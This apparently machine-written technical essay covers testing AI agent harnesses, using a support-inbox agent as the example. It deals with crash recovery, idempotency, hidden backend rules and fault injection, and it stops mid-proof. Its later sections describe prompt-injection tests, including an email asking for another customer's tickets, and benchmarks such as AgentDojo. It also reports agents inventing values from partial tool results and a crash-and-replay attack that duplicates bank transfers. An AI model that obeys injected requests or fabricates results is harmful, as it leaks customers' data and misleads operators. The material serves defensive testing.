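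Secrets can still leak in other ways. A tool that fails might include its password in the error message, and a harness that follows the MCP specification passes such errors to the model. Secrets can also leak through logs. AI SDK sends logging services only the fields that the developer selects, but its documentation warns against treating this filter as a general security boundary, since callbacks and returned results still contain the full values. OpenAI's *Context Management*, the guide to the JavaScript version, advises against keeping secrets in the object if the program will save a run to disk, for example while it waits for a person's approval. By default, an agent that runs as a tool of another agent shares the main agent's application state, so it can overwrite a value that the main agent relies on.

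All of this is easy to test with a scripted model. The tester sets the ticketing password to a unique string, makes each tool fail in turn, and searches for the string in every request to the model, every log and every saved run.

### Who should fill in the ticket number?

Suppose the customer replies in the same mail thread and attaches her bank statement, and the agent should add a note to ticket 5073. If the tool takes a ticket number and a text, the model has to copy the number from earlier in its input, and it could write 5037 instead. If ticket 5037 belongs to someone else, the ticketing system stores the note there, with details of her bank account in it, and reports success.

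OpenAI's *Function calling* advises, "Don't make the model fill arguments you already know." If the program already has the order a customer selected from a menu, the refund tool should have no order parameter, and code should supply the number. Similarly, the inbox agent's tool would take only the text of the note. The harness would look up the mail thread in its map, find ticket number 5073 and fill it in. This also protects against an email that tries to get the model to write on another customer's ticket, since the model can't specify a ticket.

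Models do get identifiers wrong. Gupta and colleagues showed three models a list of database changes and asked which tool calls had caused them. Of the wrong user identifiers the models gave, 73.5% were usernames where the tool needed internal IDs. For incidents (ServiceNow's name for reported faults), 91.2% of the wrong identifiers were the readable incident number. A service can at least reject a username in a field for internal IDs, but it has no basis for rejecting 5037.

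The argument against hiding identifiers from the model is that code makes mistakes too, and the model can't correct an identifier it never sees. Customers often reply to an old thread to complain about something new. The harness would add that complaint to the old ticket, 5073, every time, though a model that has read the message could tell that it needs a new one. The maintainers of MCP moved away from hidden state when they replaced sessions with identifiers that the model can see and pass between tools.

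It seems best to let the model choose an identifier only when the choice requires understanding the message. The reply address follows from the sender, so code should fill it in. Which ticket a message belongs to can depend on what the customer wrote, so the model should choose it. The harness can limit mistakes by accepting only ticket numbers that a tool has returned for this customer during this run, which would reject 5037. Gao and colleagues' harness has a similar check, which sends a response back to the model for correction if it contains an unconfirmed identifier. Such a check can't catch the model choosing the wrong one of the customer's own tickets.

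### A crash between two writes

The harness has to create a ticket and record that it has dealt with the message. These writes go to two different systems, and the harness can crash between them. Apache Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs, has the same problem, and its documentation covers both possible orders of the writes. Suppose the complaint is message 42 in the inbox.

In "at most once" processing, the harness saves its position before it creates the ticket. If it crashes between the two steps, message 42 is marked as done but has no ticket. After the restart, the harness continues with message 43, and nobody answers the customer.

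With "at least once" processing, the harness creates the ticket before it saves its position in the inbox. If it files ticket 5073 for message 42 and crashes before saving its position, it fetches message 42 again after the restart and files a second ticket.

In the second case the model might prevent the duplicate, because its instructions are to search before opening a ticket. But then the records are correct only if the model runs the search and the results include a ticket created a few seconds earlier.

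Kafka's documentation offers two remedies. A program can store its position in the same place as its output, so that either both change or neither does. Or each record can have a key, so that processing a message twice writes the same record twice and does no harm. Few companies can store an inbox position inside a vendor's ticketing system, but many such systems allow extra fields on a ticket. The inbox agent's harness can therefore do the following:

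1. Create the ticket with the mail service's message identifier in a field that must be unique.
2. If the ticketing system refuses because a ticket with that identifier exists, fetch that ticket and carry on.
3. Save the new inbox position.

The uniqueness rule limits each message to one ticket. The harness moves on only after step 1 or 2 has succeeded, so a message that needs a ticket will get at least one, provided someone eventually restarts the harness. Such a message therefore ends up with exactly one ticket, regardless of whether or how the model searches.

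The identifier has to come from the message, because the model may write a different one when it repeats a call. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious payee makes an agent crash just after a bank transfer. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, the model writes a new reference number, and the bank accepts the repeated transfer as a new one. None of the 12 agent frameworks it surveyed guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

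A single email can report two problems that need two tickets. If the harness detects duplicates by message identifier alone, it will block the second ticket, so it has to add something like "problem 1" and "problem 2" to the identifier. After a crash, the model might list the problems in the opposite order. The harness can avoid this by saving the model's response before acting on it and reusing that response after the restart. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) similarly requires the harness to log any call with side effects before the tool starts. In Joshi's own harness, "logged" means handed to the operating system, so the record survives if the process dies but may not survive a power cut.

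The reply to the customer is harder because most mail services will happily send the same text twice. If the crash comes just after the harness sends the reply, the restarted harness cannot tell from its own records whether the customer received it. Joshi's remedy is to give the model a result that reports the outcome as unknown and tells it to check before repeating the call. (A response lost on the network leaves the same doubt without any crash, and some services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request.)

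Restoring an agent from a checkpoint causes a similar mismatch. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planarian* that the checkpoints in agent frameworks leave out the state of remote services, so rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update. If an inbox agent is rewound to just before its "create ticket" call, its history contains no ticket, but ticket 5073 is still in the ticketing system. Their program, Planarian, records how to reverse each supported remote change, for instance by keeping the old values of a database row, and added 1–3% to the completion time of administration tasks. It cannot reverse some changes, such as sending an email that the customer has since read.

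### Generating bad sequences

All of these tests can run without a language model. A scripted model that always requests a new ticket and never searches is better, because a language model might search first and hide a fault in the harness.

In a scripted run, Joshi's tests kill the harness before, during or after a tool call, or after the second of three results, then restart it and check the records. Another test sends three messages while the agent is busy, kills the harness, and checks that each message arrives once and in order. The evidence comes from one developer and one desktop harness, which Joshi also assessed against a checklist of 30 design decisions. Eleven items held, including the crash log, 14 did not, and five went untested. In one failure, a user pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The harness recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran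 to the end in all three runs. A model that reads such a result may well run the command again.

Tests with fixed crash points cover only the situations that the tester thought of. In property-based testing, the tester instead writes down conditions that must always hold, called invariants, and a program generates many sequences of events to try to break them. Mail services can deliver messages twice or out of order, and a busy company may run several copies of the harness at once. Under all of these conditions, the inbox agent should satisfy at least five invariants:

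- Every message that needs a new ticket has exactly one ticket with its identifier.
- The saved inbox position never passes a message that the harness has not finished.
- A mail thread has at most one open ticket.
- A follow-up that arrives before the original complaint ends up on the same ticket.
- No message changes another customer's ticket.

The test below checks the first of these on three complaints from three customers. Each complaint arrives twice, in random order, and the harness crashes before one of its writes.

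```python
@given(deliveries=permutations(MESSAGES * 2),
       crash_before=integers(0, 11))
def test_one_ticket_per_message(deliveries, crash_before):
    db = TestDatabase(unique_field="source_message")
    model = AlwaysOpensTicket()

    run_until_crash(model, db, deliveries, crash_before)
    restart_and_finish(model, db, deliveries)

    for message in MESSAGES:
        assert len(db.tickets(source_message=message.id)) == 1
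```

Three messages that each arrive twice can come in 6! / (2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 different orders. Each of the six deliveries involves two writes, so each order has 12 places to crash, for 1,080 cases in total. At 30 milliseconds each, a program could try all of them in about half a minute. With ten messages there are more than two quadrillion orders, so the program has to test a sample. The tester should also remove the uniqueness rule once and confirm that the test fails. If it still passes, the simulated crashes are probably not happening between the two writes.

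The second invariant is easy to break when several messages are in progress at once. If message 43 finishes before message 42 and the harness saves 43 as its position, a crash before 42 finishes loses message 42. The harness should save a position only when every message up to it is finished, and use the list of processed identifiers to track any later messages that have finished.

Concurrency can also break the third invariant, even with the uniqueness rule in place. If a customer sends two messages in one thread within a second, two copies of the harness may each take one. Each copy searches for an open ticket and creates one if it finds none. The two searches and two creations can happen in six orders, and in four of them both searches come before either ticket exists. The customer then has two open tickets, which the ticketing system allows because the message identifiers differ. A test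 that lets one copy finish before the other starts covers only the two harmless orders. To cover the rest, the test has to pause each copy before every step and choose which one continues. Handling each thread's messages one at a time prevents the duplicate ticket.

### Rules inside the ticketing system

Hidden rules in the backend are harder to test because the agent's developers didn't write them and may not know they exist. Gupta and colleagues published *World of Workflows* in January 2026 to measure how much damage such rules do. It runs on ServiceNow, a platform that many large organisations use to manage equipment, staff requests and technical faults, and has over 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. A business rule makes an immediate change, such as setting one column from another in the same table, while a workflow can involve several steps and parts of the system. One log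 in the paper lists 88 changes in four tables.

The main example involves equipment and security clearance. Company policy forbids giving users an asset that requires a higher clearance than they have. Two workflows run in the background. One lowers a user's clearance by one level when an assignment leaves them with more than three assets. The other removes any assets for which the user's clearance is now too low.

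Suppose a user has three assets, and an agent must assign her two more, D and E, which both require exactly her current clearance. The agent assigns D. She now has four assets, so her clearance drops, and the second workflow removes any asset she is no longer cleared for. The agent then assigns E, which breaks the policy, but both calls return a success message.

The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, an agent must complete a job of about 13 steps, and Gupta and colleagues ran these in two settings. In the first, the agent sees only tool responses. In the second, it also receives an audit log, which gives the table, column, old value and new value for every relevant database change, including those that workflows make. They counted how often the agent reached the goal, and how often it did so without violating a constraint.

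| Model | Goal reached, tool responses only | Goal reached, with audit log | Goal reached with no violation, tool responses only | Goal reached with no violation, with audit log | Cost per task, without and with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% | $0.14, $0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% | $0.41, $0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% | $1.79, $3.60 |
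| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% | $3.08, $5.00 |

Gupta and colleagues report that the audit log raised task success by up to seven times. That figure matches GPT-5.1's rise from 2% to 14% in tasks completed without a violation, or from one task to seven out of 50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by a slightly larger multiple, from two tasks to 15. When tasks completed with a violation are also counted, success never doubled. The 50 tasks are five versions each of ten templates, so they are less varied than 50 unrelated tasks would be.

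The audit log helped even more when models only had to explain a violation. In another 50 tasks, they read the record of a run and had to name the violated constraint and the action responsible. GPT-5.1 got 4% right from tool responses and 42% with the log.

### Show the state, learn the rules or guard them in code?

These results support giving the model more of the hidden state, but even with the audit log, the best model completed only 30% of the jobs without a violation. Some jobs were impossible under the constraints, and no model recognised any of them, although the models were instructed to report such cases. A log also comes too late to prevent the first side effect. An agent that sees from the log that the user's clearance has dropped can still hold back E, but it has already assigned D.

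Logs also raised the price of a task by 1.6 to 2.9 times. They averaged 53,000 tokens for runs with a single violation and 109,000 for runs with several, even after Gupta and colleagues had removed system tables that can add hundreds of entries for one action. Many companies restrict access to audit logs, and a support agent that reads them would see a lot of other customers' data.

Gupta and colleagues instead favour an agent that learns how the system behaves and predicts side effects before it acts. Current models can't do this unaided. When asked to list every change that a series of actions would cause, the three models they tested got the list exactly right between 5% and 9% of the time. This shows that general models don't know ServiceNow's workflows, but Gupta and colleagues did not test whether an agent could learn them.

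In October 2026, Gao and colleagues combined learning with a guard written in code. Their harness, E-Ledger, turns each written policy into a small program that checks every tool call before it runs, then allows it, requests more evidence or blocks it. The model cannot bypass this check. The harness also keeps a two-part ledger. One part holds facts about the current task, such as a user's clearance, and the harness updates it after every tool result. The other part holds hidden rules of the system, such as "a fourth asset lowers clearance", and starts out empty.

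A second program, WorldAbduct, fills in the rules. It examines past runs for signs of an unseen side effect, such as a field that changed for no visible reason, and proposes a rule that would explain it. It then tests the rule on fresh records in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system. In one case, the first proposed rule was that the system automatically raised the cost of assets above $10,000. Tests with cheaper assets showed that there was no such threshold and the system altered the cost when it created the asset. WorldAbduct ran 64 of these checks across four models. It accepted 50 rules as proposed and eight after revision, and left six unresolved. Gao and colleagues compared the 54 facts in the final ledgers with the real workflows and found that 49 were fully correct. The other five described the right mechanism but missed some of its conditions.

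The test of E-Ledger used 20 held-out World of Workflows tasks. A task counted as safely completed if the agent reached the goal, or rightly declined an impossible task, without breaking a policy. "Plain agent" means the same model without the ledger or the guard.

| Model | Plain agent | Ledger and guard, no learned rules | Ledger and guard, with learned rules | Cost per task, plain agent and full system |
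|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 35% | 65% | $1.36, $3.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 25% | 70% | $1.70, $8.10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 75% | $0.12, $0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 50% | 80% | $0.41, $0.90 |

The plain agents did better than the models that Gupta and colleagues tested in January but still failed most tasks, so newer models have not solved the problem.

The middle column shows the results for a guard without the hidden rules. It made all four agents safer. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the share of runs without a policy violation rose from 75% to 100%. But the agent finished fewer tasks, 35% instead of 55%, so its rate of safe completion did not change. Across the four models, safe completion improved for two, stayed level for one and fell for one. A guard that checks a user's clearance before assigning asset E will approve the assignment if the ledger still lists her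 old clearance.

The learned rules made more difference than the guard. When Gao and colleagues removed the rules from the finished GLM-5.3-Flash system, safe completion fell from 75% to 40%. Removing the guard instead lowered it to 70%, a difference of one task out of 20. The full system also beat MemoHarness, a method that improves a harness from its past runs without experiments of this kind, by 5 to 15 percentage points, but that is only one to three tasks, too small a lead to mean much. The gain of six to 11 tasks over the plain agents is more convincing.

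The table leaves out the work that learning requires. WorldAbduct made between 11 and 23 checks for each model, and a check took 13 to 19 actions on average, so it needs a sandbox with the same workflows as the live system. Skipping the experiments and writing the guesses straight into the ledger avoided this work but lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's safe completion by 10 points. The held-back tasks were new versions of the same ten task types that the system had learned from. If an administrator changes a workflow, the ledger is wrong until someone runs the experiments again.

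A company that owns its ticketing system has an easier way to start, because it can see the rules that are hidden from the model. An administrator can look up the rule that puts unshipped orders on hold, and a developer can add a sentence about it to the agent's instructions. *AgenTest* (2026) takes business rules from an agent's instructions, its tool definitions and domain knowledge, and turns them into tests that each give a starting state, an event and a condition that must then hold. For the inbox agent, one such test might be: given a customer with an unshipped order, when the agent opens a billing ticket for her, then its reply mentions the delay.

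That test has to run on a copy of the real ticketing system with its rules switched on. A fake system won't put orders on hold unless the tester programs it to, so an agent could leave perfect records there and still delay real orders.

Writing rules down by hand works for a few dozen but is impractical for 4,000. A guard in code is worth building when breaking the rule would do serious harm and the harness can reliably obtain the facts the rule depends on, as with a limit on refund size. If a rule depends on what other workflows have done, the guard must reread the record just before each call or use a ledger that somebody keeps up to date.

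## Failures in what the agent receives

The inbox agent's model gets all its information about the double charge from the customer's message and tool results, and either can be misleading. Testers can reproduce misleading tool results with a fake ticketing system that fails in a chosen way on a chosen call, a method called fault injection. Four kinds of bad input need separate tests because each requires a different response.

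| What arrives | Example | What a passing agent does |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | The search returns "503 Service Unavailable" twice, then works | Repeats the search and opens one ticket |
| A malformed or truncated result | The search returns 20 of the customer's 31 tickets, and the open one is not among them | Requests the rest before opening a new ticket |
| A well-formed but wrong or outdated result | The search lists ticket 5073 as open, but the customer writes that billing closed it | Notices the contradiction and leaves the message for staff |
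| Instructions aimed at the agent | The complaint also asks for a list of another customer's tickets | Opens a ticket for the complaint and discloses nothing |

Agents notice explicit tool errors much more reliably than plausible wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and judged from each agent's next words whether it treated a tool result as a problem. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. Instructing two Claude models to check every result made no measurable difference.

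### Explicit errors

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes errors by what the agent should do next. After a temporary failure, the agent should repeat the call. If the error identifies a bad value, such as a wrongly formatted date, it should correct the value. If the service refuses access, it should stop and tell the user.

Models often respond wrongly to a failed tool call, and their response depends on where the error message appears as well as on its text. When the message stayed in the tool result, five of six open models retried a temporarily failed call in at most 37% of cases. The same five almost always acted correctly when the harness deleted the failed call and described the error in a note in the user's turn. But deleting the call made Llama models less likely to stop after an error that no retry could fix. Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of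 the time with the original message, but only 2% of the time when the harness replaced the failed call with a note. When the harness kept the failed call and put the same note after it, the model stopped every time.

These experiments used tools that only read data. Advice to retry is riskier after a failed "create ticket", since the ticket may already exist.

A test of the inbox agent should also include an error that never clears, such as an expired ticketing password. The model may correctly end with "I could not search the tickets", but the harness treats any closing sentence as the end of a normal run and marks the message as processed, so nobody would answer the customer. The test therefore has to check that the message is still waiting for staff.

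### Malformed and truncated results

A ticketing system might rename the "status" field in its search results to "state". If the harness shortens each result by picking out "status", the model then receives tickets with no status, though it would probably have understood the new name in the raw result. A tester can rename the field in the fake system's output and check that the harness reports an error. This test can run without a model. Validating results against the tool's output schema also catches the fault in production.

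Truncated results are harder to catch because they still fit the schema. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured what agents do with them. Their agents had eight tools: four for files (read, write, list a folder, check that a file exists), a restricted command line, a database query, a web request and a calculator. Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and a second way to reach it if the first failed.

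The experiment used nine types of injected fault. Three cleared on half of all retries, and the other six persisted however often the agent repeated the call. Four models made 2,100 runs with a fault, and a judge model compared each final answer with the truth. "Invented" means the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

| Fault | On retry | Correct | Invented | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
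| Partial result | Persists | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Malformed output | Persists | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Permission denied | Persists | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Timeout | Clears half the time | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Network error | Clears half the time | 58% | 14% | 28% |
| Login required | Persists | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Command failed | Persists | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| Not found | Persists | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Database locked | Clears half the time | 55% | 6% | 39% |

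Partial results led to by far the most invented answers. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38% figure for this fault is probably an underestimate, because the fault left the result unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

DeepSeek-V4 invented answers in 5.5% of all faulted runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Even DeepSeek-V4 did so in 27.2% of runs with a partial result. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their data support this, but the type of fault explains only 6.1% of the variance in whether a run ended in an invented answer, and the model only 3.8%.

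A second experiment gives better evidence about the cause because it changed only what the failing call returned. Agents invented answers in 35.2% of runs with a partial result, 19.8% with a valid but empty one and 16.0% with a refusal. They rarely questioned bad data. In 91% of runs with a partial or malformed result, they repeated the call at most once.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a "Monitor", a stronger model that steps in after a visible error, and code that checks the final answer by looking for its values in the tool results and recomputing totals. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. This raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut invented answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the agent received only partial results, though, invented answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 partial-result runs, there was no visible error and the Monitor never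 acted. The code could not help much either, because a total computed from half the rows is still correct for the rows the agent received.

### Wrong values that look right

*RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, lists several ways a well-formed value can be wrong: a near-identical item, a changed attribute, a shifted number or an outdated record. The inbox agent might similarly receive details for a different customer with the same surname, a household account labelled as a business, a charge of $58 instead of $85, or yesterday's ticket status.

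In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) tested such values separately from faults that give some signal. Their harness diagnoses a fault and picks a matching remedy, such as refreshing outdated data. They compared it with simpler harnesses on 100 simulated tasks with seven classes of fault. The table gives success rates in runs where a fault occurred.

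| Fault class | Retry only | Diagnosis and matching remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 62.9% | 79.3% |
| Unavailable tool | 64.4% | 75.3% |
| Malformed output | 68.8% | 98.2% |
| Changed schema | 62.7% | 89.6% |
| Partial response | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Outdated context | 73.1% | 100.0% |
| Contradictory evidence | 85.7% | 100.0% |

A plain retry often fixed outdated data, probably because the simulation determines separately for each attempt whether a fault occurs. A real ticketing system may well return the same outdated record on a retry.

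In a separate test, Babu and Agrawal replaced correct tool outputs with plausible wrong ones. Harnesses without a verifier returned wrong answers undetected in 13.2–17.6% of cases, and adding a verifier reduced this to zero. These simulations used no live language model, and the result with the verifier applies only to the kinds of error they simulated. In a small trial with a live model, the harness succeeded in 29 of 30 runs without the verifier and 30 of 30 with it, but this difference is too small to mean much.

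A verifier needs evidence that the result is wrong. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) get this evidence by sending further queries to the same service. They first sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned a success code with a result that did not answer the request. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large.

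The inbox agent would have this problem if the ticketing system renamed its status filter and ignored the old name. A search for a customer's open tickets would then return all of them. Let *N* be the number of tickets that a search returns. A correct service must satisfy

*N*(customer and open) + *N*(customer and not open) = *N*(customer)

If someone has 12 tickets, two of them open, a search for open tickets should return 2 and a search for the rest should return 10, which add up to the total of 12. If the service ignores the status filter, both searches return 12, and the harness detects the error because the sum is 24. An outdated search index can still pass this check, since all three counts may come from the same old data.

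The harness also needs a rule for what to do when a check fails. In tests that exposed seven open models to faults of this kind, agents answered wrongly 74.0% of the time without a guard and 70.1% when warned that the result had failed a check. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the error rate fell to 18.2%, though it ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the value, the rate fell to 1.7%. For three GPT-5.6 models, withholding the value reduced the rate from 70.2% without a guard to 0.5%.

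The guard works mostly by stopping the agent from answering, and seldom helps it find the right answer. When a quarter of tasks had faults, agents answered 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. For an inbox agent, the unanswered messages would go to staff.

### What an empty search result means

Suppose the agent searches for an open ticket and receives an empty list. There may be no such ticket. The search may have failed and some code turned the error into an empty list. Or the ticket may exist but not yet be in the search index, a separate copy of the data that the service updates after a delay. The agent should open a ticket in the first case, retry in the second, and wait or check elsewhere in the third. If it receives only an empty list in all three cases, it can't reliably choose the right action, whichever model it uses.

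Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes labelling each lookup as resolved, an empty match, a lookup error or stale, so that a failed lookup never turns into "none". Song offers this as a design method and does not measure its effect. A tester can check whether the harness preserves the distinction without running a model:

```python
def test_model_can_tell_empty_results_apart():
    no_ticket = model_input_after_search(tickets=[])
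    failed = model_input_after_search(error="503")
    not_indexed = model_input_after_search(tickets=[TICKET_5073],

index_up_to_date=False)
    assert len({no_ticket, failed, not_indexed}) == 3
```

To pass, the search result could include a status and the time of the last index update. If the ticketing system does not provide that time, the harness can at least check its own record of which mail threads belong to which tickets.

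### How a tool's wording changes the next step

A working tool can also return misleading text. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes an archive search that returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive had 4,772 for 1920.

Jeffries gave three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) the same tool results in their original wording and in a clearer wording, such as "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". With the clearer wording, unsupported claims about the total fell from 62% of answers to none. When a tool had searched only part of a document, the rate of false claims that a term was absent fell from 100% to 8%. The rate at which agents presented estimated page numbers as certain fell from 100% to 20%.

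The wording also affected models that checked the answers. Three verifiers each judged the same 30 false answers about these problems. They accepted all 30 when shown the original tool output and rejected all 30 when shown the clearer version. A second model is therefore a poor safeguard if it reads the same misleading text.

Jeffries chose cases known to cause trouble, so these rates don't show how common such errors are. The agents also could not search again, and some of the clearer texts included instructions as well as facts. Jeffries found similar wording in OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent, where a tool reported a message as not found when it was only outside the recent history the tool searched. A maintainer has merged a fix.

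A tester could give the inbox agent one of two search results, "No open tickets" or "No open tickets among the 20 most recent; 11 older tickets not searched", and count how often it requests the older tickets before opening a new one in each case.

### Instructions hidden in incoming mail

A language model receives the company's instructions, the customer's email and the tool results as one sequence of tokens. The harness labels the parts, but the labels are tokens too, and the weight the model gives them depends on its training. Text in an email can therefore influence the agent as if the company had written it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this as a mismatch of authority, since the source of the text has no right to direct the agent. A database can avoid this problem by receiving a command separately from the values it applies to, so a customer's name never runs as a command.

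Telling the agent to ignore every request in an email would make it useless, because customers write to request things. The agent has to distinguish reasonable requests, such as "Please reply in Spanish", from unreasonable ones, such as a request for another customer's tickets.

The test for the inbox agent adds such a request to the double-charge complaint. The other customer's ticket contains a unique string. After the run, code checks that no sent mail contains the string and that the customer who complained has a ticket and a reply. The tester also runs the complaint without the added request to measure how well the agent does its normal job.

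### Scoring usefulness and resistance

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, made this kind of double scoring common. According to *Bad Memory* (2026), it has 97 tasks and 629 security cases, in which the attack arrives as data from a tool. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that each trial pairs a user's task with an injected one, in a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service or office. *Heads of Security* (2026) defines the three usual scores, all of which come from the final state of the environment:

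- Clean utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack.
- Utility under attack is the share it completes when an attack is present.
- Attack success rate is the share of trials in which it completes the injected task.

An agent that refuses all work has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate is only meaningful alongside the agent's utility. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter used with DeepSeek-v4-Pro cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but clean utility (the share of tasks completed when there is no attack) fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that AutoDojo generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

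*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a case in AgentDojo in which the injected text replaced the bill that the agent was supposed to pay. No agent could have completed that task, so the loss of utility was unrelated to the agent's resistance to injection. Adding the hidden request to the complaint without removing anything avoids this problem.

*AgentDyn* (2026), a successor to AgentDojo, includes helpful instructions in the environment that the agent should follow. These instructions make it a better model of a support inbox, though its tasks are broader than email and tickets. Nearly all the defences that had done almost perfectly on earlier benchmarks struggled on it.

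Results also depend on which harmful outcome a benchmark measures. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared fixed targets with "near" targets, which are close to the user's task but wrong. On AgentDyn, attacks on fixed targets succeeded within three attempts in no more than 2.1% of cases for six of the seven models. Wrong near-target outcomes were more common, at 16.5% for Claude Opus 5, 32.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These rates count only injections that the agent reached. A comparable failure for the inbox agent would be a valid ticket on the wrong account, which is much harder to spot than an email to a stranger.

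*LivePI* (2026) tested five models on 50 email attack cases each and found success rates of 2% to 20%, or between one and ten successful attacks per model.

A filter that reads only the email also cannot verify claims about what the user has allowed. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) built a set of 8,400 emails in which paired versions differ by one clause, such as a false claim that the user has authorised the agent to reply. Two detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. The inbox agent's test set should therefore include requests that are legitimate under one set of company instructions and forbidden under another.

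### Is the model or the interface at fault?

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific databases that agents can use through a shared set of tools, and confirmed 91 silent failures. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the code that turns those interfaces into tools. They recorded only five misinterpretations by the agent. However, they found candidate failures by comparing documentation, interfaces and tools, which is better at finding interface faults than errors of judgement.

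To measure the effect of the interface, a tester has to keep the model, instructions, question and underlying records fixed and change only the text of the tool result. Jeffries varied the wording in this way, and Kaynar and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a partial result with a refusal. To compare models, the tester gives each one identical input. If they all fail, the tester should next check whether the input contained enough information for them to succeed.

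*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives an example in which a lookup returns only the first match, so the agent receives one record whether one or two fit. The café's ticket went wrong in this way, because the model received one account and no sign that there was another. A low score on such a test reflects the lookup more than the agent.

Both comparisons also need repeated fault-free runs. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, which is within normal variation. Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

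Some failures involve both the model and its surroundings. In tests by Dip and colleagues, most of the agents that received a warning still reported a count despite having evidence that it was wrong. Adding one sentence that allowed agents to abstain prevented most of the wrong answers, so the instructions seem to have contributed to what looks like a model failure.

In another case, Jeffries's archive used separate numbers for documents and page scans, and agents presented document numbers as scan numbers. Labelling the document numbers reduced the error rate only from 100% to 94%. Although the models got it wrong even with this information, Jeffries recommends changing the interface by adding code that checks which kind of number it has received.

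## Writes that may or may not have happened

If a search fails, the agent can run it again without doing any harm. Writes are harder. Suppose the inbox agent requests "create ticket" for the double charge, and the harness sends the request, waits 30 seconds for an answer, and gives up with a timeout error. The ticketing system may or may not have created the ticket. This is an ambiguous write, and at least five different things could have happened. (The search in the third column reads the current records without any delay.)

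| What happened to the request | What the harness receives | What an immediate search finds | Tickets once everything has finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran | Timeout | Nothing | 0 |
| It ran, but the network lost the response | Timeout | Ticket 5073 | 1 |
| It is still in a queue and will run later | Timeout | Nothing | 1 |
| It stopped halfway | Timeout | Ticket 5073 without the customer's message | 1, incomplete |
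| It ran twice | Success | Tickets 5073 and 5074 | 2 |

The harness sees the same timeout in four cases: the request never ran, it is still in a queue, it left the ticket incomplete, or it succeeded but the response was lost. Searching for the ticket identifies the last two cases but can't distinguish the first two. A request can also run twice if part of the network gets no confirmation of a delivery and delivers the request again. The harness then receives an ordinary success message, so nothing prompts it to search.

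An error from the service, like a timeout, may not show whether a write happened, because the program handling the request can create the ticket and then crash while preparing its response. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, therefore never treats a timeout, a missing response or a dead process as evidence that a write did not happen.

### Exactly-once, read-back and idempotency keys

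A run is exactly-once if every write the task requires takes effect exactly one time. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) counts writes over the whole run, so an agent that charges a customer twice fails even if it refunds one of the charges.

An agent can use a read-back, a query made after a write, to check whether the write took effect. For example, it can search for the ticket and create it again only if the search finds nothing.

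The other way is to use an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but creating a ticket is not. To make creation safe to repeat, the caller sends a unique string with the request, and the service stores that string with its response. If another request arrives with the same string, the service returns the stored response instead of creating another ticket. Zendesk's *Ticketing*, the documentation of a widely used ticketing system, describes such a key for creating tickets. Each response has a header that reads "miss" for a new key and "hit" for a repeated one, so a caller that retries after a timeout learns whether the first request worked.

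### Why a read-back cannot always prevent duplicates

Li proves that an agent that relies on read-backs alone will sometimes create duplicates. The proof has four premises:

- The write is not idempotent, and the service accepts no key for it.
- The call times out at time *t*₀. In one world the request never runs, and in another it runs at *t*₀ + δ.
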